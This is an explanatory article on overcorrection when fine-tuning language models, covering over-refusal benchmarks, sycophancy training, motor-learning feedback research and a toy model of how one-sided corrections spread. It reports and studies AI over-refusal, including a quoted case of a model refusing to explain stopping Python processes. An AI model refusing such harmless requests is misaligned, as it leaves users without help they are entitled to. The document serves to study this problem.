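# Overcorrection from dense, targeted feedback in fine-tuning language models

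## What targeted corrections are and how overcorrection is measured

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities that depend on the text so far. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on much less data so that it behaves as an assistant should. Much of fine-tuning consists of targeted corrections, which are training examples or rewards meant to change one specific behaviour. Overcorrection occurs when a correction also changes behaviour in cases where the old behaviour was right.

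The best-known example of overcorrection is a model refusing a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal (some papers write "false refusal" or "exaggerated safety"), and a harmless request that resembles a harmful one is called a look-alike request. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints a 2023 exchange in which a user asked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 how to kill all the Python processes on a server, which means stopping running programs written in the Python programming language. The model apologised and said it "should not provide recommendations about harming processes or systems". Lambert says such refusals have become less prominent over time, but they still occur. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a model that reasons in writing before it answers,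 yet declined to explain how to terminate processes because doing so without proper knowledge "can lead to unintended consequences".

Training a model against sycophancy can make it too resistant to correction. Many models show sycophancy by dropping a correct answer as soon as a user calls it wrong. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to keep its correct answers when a user objected. On a set of true-or-false factual claims, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell by 32.9 percentage points. But when it had started with a wrong answer and then received a reference note supporting the right one, the share of mistakes it corrected also fell, by 53.7 points.

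### How fine-tuning changes a model

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies a request x and the response the model ought to give, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities) so as to lower a loss:

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to each token yₜ of the desired response, given the request and the tokens before it. The loss falls as those probabilities rise. To teach refusal, the developer pairs a request for bomb-making instructions with a refusal, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of that refusal more likely after that request. Because the same parameters produce the answers to every other request, this adjustment can also make refusals more likely after other requests.

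In preference training, a person or another model reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a number, the reward. Developers usually assume that a judge prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If A's reward is 2 and B's is 1, the judge has about a 73% chance of picking A. The language model then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters toward responses that score well. Lambert notes that supervised fine-tuning updates the model token by token, whereas RLHF works on the response as a whole and also shows the model what to avoid.

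Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Ma and colleagues used on Llama-3.1-8B, skips the reward model and applies the comparisons to the language model itself:

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ] )

In this formula, π₀ is the model before training. The loss falls when the chosen response has gained more probability relative to π₀ than the rejected one has. The number β controls how strongly the comparisons pull the model away from π₀.

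RLHF usually has an explicit restraint of the same kind. The developer subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the original, which is the average of log π − log π₀ over responses that the new model writes. This KL penalty restrains wanted and unwanted changes alike. Suppose a model can only answer or refuse, and training moves its chance of refusing some request from 10% to 90%. The divergence for that request is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76, whether the request is for help making a bomb or stopping a Python process. Developers also compute the penalty on the training requests, so if those include no look-alikes, drift in the answers to look-alikes does not increase the penalty.

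### Four properties of a set of corrections

The phrase "dense targeted feedback" can refer to four different properties, which an invented training set helps to distinguish. In this example, a developer has a model attempt 1,000 requests on dangerous subjects. A reviewer gives feedback on 100 of the attempts, assigning each whole answer a single low reward because the model should have refused. The scope of the corrections is the set of requests the developer intends them to apply to, which here is requests for help hurting someone. Each later row of the table changes one property of the original training set.

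| Version | Attempts | Attempts with feedback | Share | Rewards per answer | Contrast examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | one | 0 |
| More corrections | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | one | 0 |
| Larger share | 200 | 100 | 50% | one | 0 |
| More detail | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | one per sentence | 0 |
| Two-sided | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | one | 50 |

Feedback is denser when the reviewer comments on a larger share of the attempts or on more parts of each attempt.

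A correction set is one-sided when it shows only when to adopt the new behaviour and never when to keep the old one. Every version except the last is one-sided. The two-sided version includes contrast examples, which resemble the corrected cases but call for the old behaviour. For example, the user asks how to kill a Python process, and the reviewer rewards the model for answering. Swapping in these contrast examples cuts the number of refusal examples from 100 to 50, so any fall in over-refusal might come from having fewer refusal examples. Adding 50 contrast examples to the original 100 refusals keeps the number of refusals constant, but raises the total number of correction examples to 150 and their share to 15%. An experimenter needs both comparisons to attribute a fall in over-refusal to the balance of the examples.

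Real training sets fit this scheme imperfectly. In supervised fine-tuning the model makes no attempts, so the closest equivalent to a share is the proportion of corrections in the mixture. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 examples, 200 of which paired a harmful request with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mixed 1,000 refusals, a little under 5% of the total, with 20,000 ordinary examples, and the resulting models refused more than 20% of look-alike requests. Ordinary examples made up at least nine-tenths of each mixture, but neither basic mixture was designed to include contrast examples. A request for a tiramisu recipe, which *Think Before Refusal* gives as a typical ordinary request, contains none of the alarming words that a look-alike shares with a harmful request.

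The detail of feedback is also hard to measure. Supervised fine-tuning supplies a target for every token, but when the target is a stock refusal, the tokens carry no information about what made the request harmful. The number of corrections also differs from the number of times the algorithm uses them. Ma and colleagues used only 336 pairs to teach Llama-3.1-8B to maintain its position, and trained on each pair three times.

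### Over-refusal: XSTest and OR-Bench

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests and counting the refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings (where to buy a can of coke), while others involve a harmless target (how to gut a fish) or a harmless setting (how to build a weapon in Minecraft). Other types ask for definitions, historical facts or the private details of fictional characters. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, made with as few edits as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

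Human readers sorted every response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which meant any mixture of refusing and answering. For Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, they found 38% full and 21.6% partial refusals on the safe questions. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave figures of 30.4% and 5.6%. A program that looked for stock openings such as "I'm sorry" gave a combined refusal rate of 48.4%, and it wrongly counted another model's condolences on a dead hamster as a refusal. The models ranked in broadly the same order under each method, but refusal rates are hard to compare between studies that score responses differently.

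The Llama 2 figures depended on the system prompt as well as on training. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before each conversation, and Meta's original one, used in the test, stressed safety. When Röttger and colleagues removed it and left the model's parameters unchanged, full refusals fell from 38% to 14%. Lambert likewise warns against blaming the training method alone for the Python refusal, since system prompts and separate safety filters also shape what a user sees. A study of overcorrection therefore has to hold both the system prompt and the filters fixed.

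XSTest consists of short, single English questions, and by 2024 the better models answered nearly all of the safe ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of prompts to make a larger and harder test. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each into five harmless ones that models might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused, and 600 harmful prompts to check that models still refuse harmful requests.

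Measured against expert labels, the vote accepted 16% of unsafe prompts and rejected 4% of safe ones. If a tenth of the candidates were unsafe, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be unsafe. That is tolerable across 80,000 prompts, but it could matter more in the hard subset, because selecting prompts that several models refused also selects unsafe prompts that the models were right to refuse. Cui and colleagues regard the full set as the better guide to normal use.

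### Changed answers: the yielding and updating rates

Testing for stubbornness takes two turns. Ma and colleagues first ask the model a question and record whether its answer is right. If the answer is right, the user names a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure, without giving a reason. If it is wrong, the next message contains a note that supports the right answer. In one of their examples, a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, reads a note about Max Bruch's first concerto, and changes its answer to Bruch.

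The two rates have different denominators:

yielding rate = correct answers abandoned after a bare objection ÷ all initially correct answers

updating rate = wrong answers put right after the note ÷ all initially wrong answers

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and then abandons 30 of those answers under pressure, its yielding rate is 50%. If it corrects 30 of its 40 wrong answers after reading the notes, its updating rate is 75%. A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. Training can also change how many questions the model gets right at the start, in which case each rate covers a different set of questions before and after training. The wording of the second message also matters, as all four models that Ma and colleagues tested had a lower average updating rate when the same note came as the user's own opinion instead of as a reference note.

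### Why the corrected fault is not enough to count

If a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and then measures only how many it refuses, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Röttger and colleagues call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". Similarly, a model that never changes an answer has a perfect yielding rate of zero, but its updating rate is also zero. XSTest pairs its safe questions with unsafe counterparts because a model that complies with every request would score perfectly on the safe questions alone. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also measures both, reporting compliance with XSTest's safe questions and with harmful requests from other test sets.

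Even together, tests of harmful prompts and general ability can miss overcorrection. Si and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-70B on the same requests, one with plain refusals and one with a written rationale before each refusal. Both versions complied with 1% or less of the harmful prompts in two test sets, and their scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by at most a point. But on XSTest's safe questions, which resemble harmful requests, one version complied 64% of the time and the other 96%.

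Over-refusal is common enough to distort comparisons between models. Across 32 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones. Ranking these models by how many harmful requests they refused would therefore have largely ranked them by over-refusal too. Because the models were finished products from different companies, the correlation cannot isolate the effect of any one correction.

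### The competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why corrections change behaviour they were not meant to change. The frequency view is that a learner that receives feedback on nearly every attempt comes to depend on it or to overreact to each correction. The similarity view, which Lu and colleagues support, is that training on one-sided examples spreads the new behaviour to requests the model processes similarly. The inference view is that the model infers a general trait, such as extreme caution, from narrow corrections and then shows that trait everywhere. The coarseness view is that a single judgement on a whole answer does not identify which part was wrong, so training also changes parts that were right.

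## The case that frequent feedback harms learning: evidence from human movement

The view that frequent feedback harms learning comes from research on how people learn movements, such as pushing a lever in a set rhythm or putting a golf ball. In a 1984 review, Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis, which holds that feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice but harms it later, when the feedback is gone. They meant augmented feedback, the information a coach or device adds to what learners can see and feel. Experiments most often use knowledge of results, which is a report of the outcome, such as how long a movement took. Dense feedback in this research means feedback on a large share of attempts.

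Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016), in *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, describe two kinds of harm that the hypothesis attributes to frequent feedback. Learners who are told their result after every attempt come to rely on it and neglect their own senses, so their performance falls when the feedback stops. They also keep adjusting movements that were already close to the target, which makes their movements less consistent. According to the hypothesis, occasional feedback makes learners judge their other attempts for themselves. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, describe a balance in which guidance helps when learners use it to reduce error and hurts when they depend on it.

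### Practice performance and lasting learning

Testing the hypothesis requires a retention test, which is a later test without feedback. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988), a report for the US Army, explains that learners may do well in practice because feedback is guiding them, and that they lose this help when the feedback stops. Comparing groups at the end of practice therefore mixes learning with temporary help. If every group later performs without feedback, any remaining difference comes from what they learned or how much they forgot. Almost all earlier research on feedback and movement had neglected this distinction and suggested that more feedback was always better. The Army had a practical interest in the question because soldiers firing through dust or smoke often cannot see whether they hit the target.

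Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, extended the argument to verbal learning. They argued that typical training procedures are "far from optimal" because trainers assume that whatever speeds improvement during training also produces lasting skill.

Salmoni and colleagues found only a few experiments that included a retention test. In two of them, by Ho and Shea (1978) and by Johnson, Wicks and Ben-Sira (1981), people learned a simple positioning movement and were told how they had done ten times in all. Some made ten attempts and received feedback after each, while others made 100 attempts and received feedback after one in ten. The people with feedback on 10% of attempts made larger errors during practice but smaller ones on an unaided test on a later day. However, because both groups received the same number of feedbacks, the group with less frequent feedback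 had to practise ten times as much, and the extra practice might by itself explain their smaller errors on the later test.

### Correcting random error

A short calculation shows when needless adjustments make a learner worse. Suppose someone is throwing darts at a target at position 0. On throw n she aims at aₙ, and the dart lands at xₙ = aₙ + eₙ, where eₙ is random error with an average of zero and variance s². She sees where it landed and shifts her aim by a fraction g of the error:

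aₙ₊₁ = aₙ − g xₙ = (1 − g) aₙ − g eₙ

After enough throws, the variance of her aim settles at some value V. The random error on a throw is independent of the aim before it, so V must satisfy

V = (1 − g)² V + g² s²

which gives V = g s²/(2 − g). Adding the random error of the throw itself gives the variance of where the darts land:

total variance = s² + g s²/(2 − g) = 2s²/(2 − g)

If she corrects every error in full (g = 1), she doubles the variance. When her aim is perfect and a dart lands 3 cm to the left by chance, she moves her aim 3 cm to the right, so her next throw will land 3 cm too far right on average. If she corrects only a fifth of each error (g = 0.2), the variance is 11% above s².

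However, small corrections fix a real fault more slowly. If her aim starts 10 cm off, correcting each error in full removes the bias after one throw on average, while correcting a fifth of each error leaves a bias of about 3.3 cm after five throws and 1.1 cm after ten. Large corrections therefore suit early practice, when most of the error comes from bad aim, and small ones suit later practice, when most of it is chance.

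The formula has no term for how often the feedback comes. Suppose she sees the result of only a random half of her throws and keeps her aim unchanged after the others. Her aim then improves half as fast but settles at the same variance, because a throw without feedback neither adds noise to her aim nor removes any. Less frequent feedback makes her steadier only if it also leads her to make smaller corrections or to average several results before correcting. If she waits for ten results and then corrects their mean in full, the total variance is 1.1s² instead of 2s². The noise argument therefore supports the guidance hypothesis only if frequent feedback leads to large corrections.

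### Ways to give less feedback

Researchers have tried several schedules, which differ in how much information they withhold. The examples in the table cover 100 attempts.

| Schedule | When feedback comes | Attempts the learner gets information about |
|---|---|---|
| Full | After every attempt | 100 |
| Reduced | After every second attempt | 50 |
| Faded | After every attempt at first, then less and less often | Perhaps 50, mostly early ones |
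| Summary | After every tenth attempt, covering the last ten | 100 |
| Tolerance band | Only when the error exceeds a set limit | 100 |

Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) point out in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?* that the last two schedules withhold less information than they seem to. Under a tolerance band, learners who receive no feedback can infer that their attempt was close enough. In summary feedback, which Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) studied experimentally, learners eventually see the result of every attempt, but too late to adjust the next one.

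Faded feedback fits the dart calculation well because it gives most corrections while the learner's aim is still poor. The evidence that fading works better than spreading feedback evenly is weaker than this reasoning. Chen, in *High Contextual Interference and Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results (KR)*, compared the two schedules on a task that required people to time their responses to varying stimuli, and found the best retention with feedback spread evenly over 30% of attempts.

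### Experiments in favour of less feedback

Schmidt and Shapiro tried to repeat the early findings with the amount of practice held constant. They had 48 students learn to move a slide along a track in exactly 550 milliseconds, reversing direction twice. One group made 102 attempts and heard its time after each. Another made 102 attempts but heard its time only after every third, 34 times in all. To check whether the number of results was what mattered, another group made only 34 attempts and heard its time after each.

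During practice, the students who heard every third result made somewhat larger errors than those who heard all 102. Ten minutes later, without feedback, these two groups were about equally accurate. After two days, the students who had heard fewer results were slightly more accurate, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Schmidt and Shapiro call this "only weak support" in their discussion, yet they write in their opening summary that a lower share of feedback "results in superior retention".

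The best-known positive result came from the same laboratory two years later, when Carolee Winstein and Schmidt published experiments on moving a lever in a particular pattern. *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Acquisition of Skills in Rats* (Reid and Bolton Swafford, 2020) reports, in its review of the human research, that people who received results on 50% of attempts did worse in practice than people who received them on 100%, but retained the skill better. Marschall and colleagues list the study as having 58 participants and an effect size of 0.67. An effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. But the first experiment in Winstein and Schmidt's paper did not show the predicted reversal.

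Schmidt and Shapiro got a clearer result from summary feedback. This time 72 students had to complete the slide movement in exactly one second. All of them made 140 attempts, and they saw a graph of their times after every 1, 5, 10 or 15 attempts. The researchers measured bias, meaning how far a student's average time lay from one second in either direction. In practice, bias rose with the length of the summary, from 22.3 milliseconds with a graph after every attempt to 31.8, 48.4 and 52.1 with the longer summaries. Ten minutes later there was no significant difference between the groups. After two days the order had reversed, and bias was about 51 milliseconds for students who had seen every result at once but 26 for those who had waited for fifteen. (One sentence of the report attaches these two figures to the opposite groups, against its own repeated description of the trend.)

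The noise argument does not explain this pattern well. It implies that the students who saw each result immediately should have varied more from attempt to attempt during practice. Their standard deviation was higher, at 30.8 milliseconds against 26.0 for the students given the longest summaries, but the differences among the groups were not significant. The harm also appeared only after two days. If needless corrections had left the students' aim in the wrong place, it should have shown up after ten minutes as well.

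Schmidt and Shapiro suggested that students learned to judge their own errors while they waited for a summary. Students who had received frequent results tended to drift further off during the delayed test, as if they didn't notice, while the group with the longest summaries improved. That explanation is closer to dependence on feedback than to overcorrection. But when the researchers made other students guess their own times during practice, the guessing had no significant effect on a test ten minutes later.

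Marschall and colleagues describe an experiment by Goodwin and Meeuwsen (1995) on tolerance bands in golf putting. Sixty people made 100 practice putts each. One group heard the result of every putt, and a second heard it only when they missed the target distance by more than 10%. For a third group this limit shrank from 20% to 5% during practice, and for a fourth it grew from zero to 20%. The group that heard every result putted best during practice, but the group with the constant 10% limit putted best on both the immediate and the later retention test. The 10% limit both reduced the number of results people heard and spared them from reacting to small misses, so the experiment cannot show how much each of these helped.

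### Contrary results and task complexity

Fujii and colleagues found the opposite. Twenty blindfolded adults learned an arm movement that resembled a hook punch, while a tone grew louder as their elbow and shoulder angles strayed from a target pattern. Everyone made 100 practice reaches, with half hearing the tone on every reach and half on every second one. Those who had heard it on every reach followed the pattern more closely when tested without it, both immediately after practice and the next day. The difference was about one standard deviation, although with ten people in each group its 95% interval runs from just above zero to almost two. The guidance hypothesis also predicts that people who always hear the tone will become more variable, but they did not.

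The experimenters created the target by distorting each person's normal reach, so learners had to work it out almost entirely from the tone. The full-feedback group heard the tone on 100 reaches and the other group on 50, so a higher share of reaches with feedback also meant more feedback in total. The full-feedback group may have done better simply because it had more information about what to do.

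*Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues, 2024) compared four feedback frequencies. Sixty young adults stood on a seesaw and tried to keep it level for 30 seconds per trial. Depending on their group, a screen showed them how far the seesaw was from level during 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of twelve training trials. Only the 67% group was steadier than before, both right after training and a day later, and the 100% group got worse overnight. The researchers concluded that the guidance hypothesis is correct and recommended giving feedback on about 67% of practice trials.

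That recommendation goes beyond the data. The groups changed differently over time, but they did not differ significantly from one another in any test. The researchers also chose their group size by assuming an effect of 1.3 standard deviations, far larger than the average effect in this field. The guidance hypothesis alone does not explain why feedback on two-thirds of the trials should help when feedback on one-third does not.

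A popular explanation for these conflicting findings is that frequent feedback harms the learning of simple movements but helps with complex ones. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) taught people slalom movements on a ski simulator and stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*. Fujii and colleagues also favour this explanation, and some of their participants called the arm movement very demanding.

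The dart calculation suggests why complexity might matter. People master a simple task quickly, and after that most of their remaining error is chance, so a learner who adjusts after each result is mainly correcting noise. In a complex task, real faults last longer, so each result is more likely to reveal one. Marschall and colleagues note that in most of these studies, including the golf one, learners seem to have reached their final level after the first or second block of practice. If so, golfers who heard every result spent most of their 100 putts hearing about errors they could no longer reduce.

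Yet feedback on fewer faults has also helped with a very complex movement. In *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill* (2013), Sadowski, Mastalerz and Niznikowski spent sixteen weeks teaching 30 boys aged about eleven to do a round-off followed by a backward somersault. Coaches told half the boys about every error and the other half only about errors in the key elements of the movement, such as body position at take-off. Each boy made 640 attempts. Judges gave the boys who heard only about key errors higher scores than the boys who heard about every error, by 6% a day after training ended and by 7% a week after.

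The corresponding effect sizes, 3.18 and 3.65, are very large, although these boys received only about 30% fewer comments (5.5 per session against 7.9). Such a modest reduction seems unlikely to have produced such large effects. Their coaches had also chosen which faults to mention, which may have mattered more than how often they commented.

The type of feedback could also explain some of the conflict. Fujii and colleagues used sound, and Marco-Ahulló and colleagues mention a study of adolescents in which sound on every trial worked better than on fewer trials. They also describe a brain-imaging experiment in which people who learned from visual feedback showed more activity in specific sensory areas, even after the feedback stopped, while people who learned from sound showed less. People may come to depend more on a screen than on a tone, but too few studies have compared the two while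 varying the frequency to establish this.

The effect may also depend on which part of a movement people are learning. *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing* addresses earlier suggestions that less feedback helps people learn a movement's overall pattern but hinders them in learning its scale, such as its total duration. A pianist might learn the rhythm of a phrase better with occasional feedback but its tempo better with constant feedback. Marschall and colleagues' detailed results partly support this, since they found no significant effect when people learned only the scale. However, their abstract lists scale learning among the conditions under which frequent feedback does harm.

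Research on children is also inconclusive. Van der Veer, Verbecque and colleagues (2022), in *How can instructions and feedback with external focus be shaped*, reviewed thirteen studies, eight on feedback frequency. Evidence on accuracy was mostly conflicting or absent. For movement quality, limited evidence favoured feedback on every attempt. All twelve randomised trials in the review had a high risk of bias.

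### The pooled evidence

In a meta-analysis, Marschall and colleagues combined effect sizes from 40 studies, which should reveal a small effect that single experiments miss. At the end of practice, groups with reduced feedback were less accurate than groups with full feedback, with an effect size of −0.21. On retention tests at least a day later, the reduced-feedback groups were more accurate, with an effect size of 0.22. The test statistics imply 95% intervals of about −0.40 to −0.02 for practice and 0.01 to 0.43 for delayed retention. On tests within a few minutes of practice, the effect size was 0.15, with an interval of about −0.05 to 0.35.

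These averages have the signs that the guidance hypothesis predicts, but Marschall and colleagues calculated that three more studies with no effect would bring the delayed advantage below 0.2. They then looked for such studies among those they had excluded for reporting too few statistics. On delayed retention, 15 of the 25 included studies supported the hypothesis, compared with 4 of the 23 excluded ones. Researchers had evidently reported their statistics more fully when the results matched the prediction, so the pooled estimate is probably too high.

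Selective emphasis adds to the problem. Marschall and colleagues cite a 1989 paper in which Wulf and Schmidt reported 23 results. Six were statistically significant and only one of those fitted the guidance hypothesis, but in their discussion Wulf and Schmidt treated that one as general support for the hypothesis.

Marschall and colleagues found stronger effects under some conditions. In studies with more than 90 practice attempts, reduced feedback improved delayed retention by 0.55, and it would take 16 more studies with no effect to bring that figure below 0.2. The improvement was 0.38 in laboratory tasks, but sports tasks showed no consistent pattern. Marschall and colleagues suggest this is because athletes can usually see the outcome of a movement for themselves and so depend less on feedback from others. But they split the data in many such ways, and some groups contained only a handful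 of studies, so a few large effects could have appeared by chance.

Their results on consistency count against the overcorrection half of the hypothesis. If feedback on every attempt caused needless adjustments, people who received it should have been less consistent. The groups did not differ significantly during practice. A few minutes later, the group that had received full feedback was more consistent by 0.22, although that result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

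*Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) pooled more data, with 75 comparisons from 61 papers and 2,228 participants. It found that reducing feedback had no significant effect on performance during practice, soon afterwards or on delayed tests. Results varied widely between experiments, but none of the features it examined significantly explained the variation, which also makes any simple account based on complexity harder to defend.

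They also judged the experiments severely underpowered, meaning too small to detect plausible effects. The comparisons averaged about 30 people. With 15 in each group, a difference must reach roughly 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, such an experiment has less than a one in ten chance of detecting it, and any significant benefit it finds will be more than three times the true one. A reliable test would need almost 400 people in each group. A striking result from a single experiment, on either side, is therefore weak evidence about the usual size of the effect.

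*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* examines whether the effect of reduced feedback depends on when learners are tested. Its researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a method to suit the result. They identified 74 eligible articles, but most lacked the necessary data, so they wrote to the original researchers and, where that failed, read values off published graphs. The final analysis covered 37 studies and 1,145 participants. Reduced feedback improved performance by 0.06 on immediate retention tests and by 0.21 on delayed ones. The difference was not significant (p = 0.47), and that p-value implies a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −0.26 to 0.56. The data are therefore compatible with either no change over time or quite a large one.

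The timing of a retention test matters because people may do badly on it without having learned less. Marschall and colleagues point out that removing feedback changes the task for people who have always had it, whereas people on a reduced schedule are already used to working without it. If that were the only reason for the advantage of reduced feedback, the advantage should be greatest straight after practice and then shrink. Instead, the overall average advantage grows with time in both meta-analyses, from 0.15 to 0.22 and from 0.06 to 0.21. This fits poorer learning under frequent feedback better than temporary disruption, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out either.

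The three meta-analyses also cover some of the same experiments, so their results are not independent. Together they are consistent with a benefit of about a fifth of a standard deviation from giving less feedback, but selective reporting could account for some or all of it. Even the advantage of full feedback during practice, which Schmidt and Shapiro treated as established, was not significant in McKay and colleagues' larger sample.

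The methodological claim of the guidance hypothesis, that performance with feedback is a poor guide to performance without it, has held up best. In Schmidt and Shapiro's summary experiment, the groups ranked in a completely different order with feedback than without it. The hypothesis also led to the useful practical finding that coaches need not comment on every attempt, because on average learners seem to lose little or nothing when coaches skip some. Marschall and colleagues call this "exoneration". It may not apply to learners who have no other way of knowing the target, like the blindfolded adults in the arm-movement experiment.

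The evidence from people does not establish that frequent feedback in itself causes overcorrection. Reacting too strongly to each error does make performance worse, as the dart calculation shows, but how strongly a learner reacts can vary independently of how often feedback arrives. Most of the experiments varied how often people heard their results and let them decide how much to change in response.

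## The case that one-sided corrections spread to similar requests

In fine-tuning, an algorithm sets how much the model changes after each correction, based on the loss and a number the developer chooses, called the learning rate. Researchers can therefore estimate how a correction on one request changes the answer to another. The similarity view, that one-sided corrections spread to requests the model processes similarly, starts from that estimate.

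### How one correction changes other answers

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of a single training step into factors. Suppose the algorithm takes a step on request x, whose desired response begins with the token y. For another request x′, the log-probabilities of the possible first tokens change by about

Δ log π(x′) = −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

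The model scores every token and converts the scores into probabilities. G(x, y) is the gap between the probabilities the model currently assigns after request x and the target, which puts all the probability on y. The gap is large when the model is unlikely to give the desired response and close to zero once it gives that response reliably.

K(x′, x) measures how similar the two requests are inside the model. For each parameter, it multiplies the effect on the scores for x by the effect on the scores for x′, then adds up these products over all the parameters. K is large when the same parameters affect the scores for both requests in the same way. A(x′) converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Because probabilities sum to one, a higher score for one token makes the others less likely. The learning rate η scales the whole step. The formula is first-order, so it omits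 terms in η², which are small when the steps are small.

K is the only factor that involves both requests. If K is zero, no number of corrections on x will change the answer to x′. A refusal learned on x carries over to x′ when K is large, whether or not the developer wanted it to. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same process explains some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the response it learned for another.

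### A worked example

A toy model with three weights shows where the similarity comes from. The model either refuses or answers each request, after scoring it on violent wording, a human target and a computing subject. "How do I kill a person?" scores (2, 1, 0), "How do I kill a Python process?" scores (2, 0, 1), and a request for a tiramisu recipe scores (0, 0, 0). The model multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results to a constant to get the log-odds of refusing, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a refusal. The weights start at zero and the constant is −4.595, so at first the model has a 1% chance of refusing any request.

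In this model, a weight affects the log-odds in proportion to the feature's score, so the similarity of two requests is the sum of the products of their scores. The harmful request's similarity is 2×2 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 5 with itself and 2×2 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 4 with the Python question. Dividing by 5 gives the Python question a relative similarity of 0.8. The recipe's is zero.

Suppose each correction adds 0.02 to the log-odds of refusing the harmful request. It then adds 0.016 to the log-odds of refusing the Python question. A contrast example on the Python question subtracts 0.02 from the log-odds of refusing that question and 0.016 from the log-odds of refusing the harmful request.

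| Corrections | Contrast examples | Refusal of the harmful request | Refusal of the Python question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 200 | 0 | 36% | 20% |
| 400 | 0 | 97% | 86% |
| 200 | 125 | 7% | 2% |
| 400 | 250 | 36% | 4% |

With 200 corrections and no contrast examples, the model refuses the harmful request 36% of the time and wrongly refuses the Python question 20% of the time. With 400 corrections and 250 contrast examples, which is more than three times as much feedback in total, it refuses the harmful request just as often but the Python question only 4% of the time.

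The contrast examples made refusal depend more on whether the target is human and less on violent wording such as "kill". After 200 corrections alone, the weight on violent wording is 1.6 and the weight on a human target is 0.8. After 400 corrections and 250 contrast examples, these weights are 1.2 and 1.6, and the weight on a computing subject is −1.0.

The effects of contrast examples also spread to similar requests. Adding 125 of them to 200 corrections cuts refusal of the harmful request from 36% to 7%, so the developer also needs more corrections. Contrast examples can also overcorrect. A request for help crashing a hospital's computers might score (2, 0, 1), the same as the Python question, and the model would then refuse it only 4% of the time.

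The number of examples needed rises steeply with the similarity, s, between the harmful request and the look-alike. If a developer uses n corrections and s × n contrast examples, the log-odds of refusing the look-alike stay where they started, and those of refusing the harmful request rise by 0.02n(1 − s²). When s is 0.8, reaching 36% refusal of the harmful request this way takes about 556 corrections and 444 contrast examples. When s is 0.95, it takes about 2,050 and 1,950, because the two kinds of example nearly cancel out. Lowering the similarity would require fewer examples. If s were 0.4, 200 corrections without any contrast examples would raise refusal of the look-alike to only 5%.

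The frequency of corrections makes no difference in this example. Two hundred corrections produce the same total change whether the reviewer gives them over 200 attempts or 2,000. Four hundred one-sided corrections do far more damage than 200, but the right balance of examples can offset that extra damage.

The example assumes that every correction has the same force. In real training, G shrinks as the model approaches the desired response, so later corrections do less than earlier ones. For the same reason, a contrast example has almost no effect on a model that already answers it, and starts to counteract refusals only once they have begun to spread.

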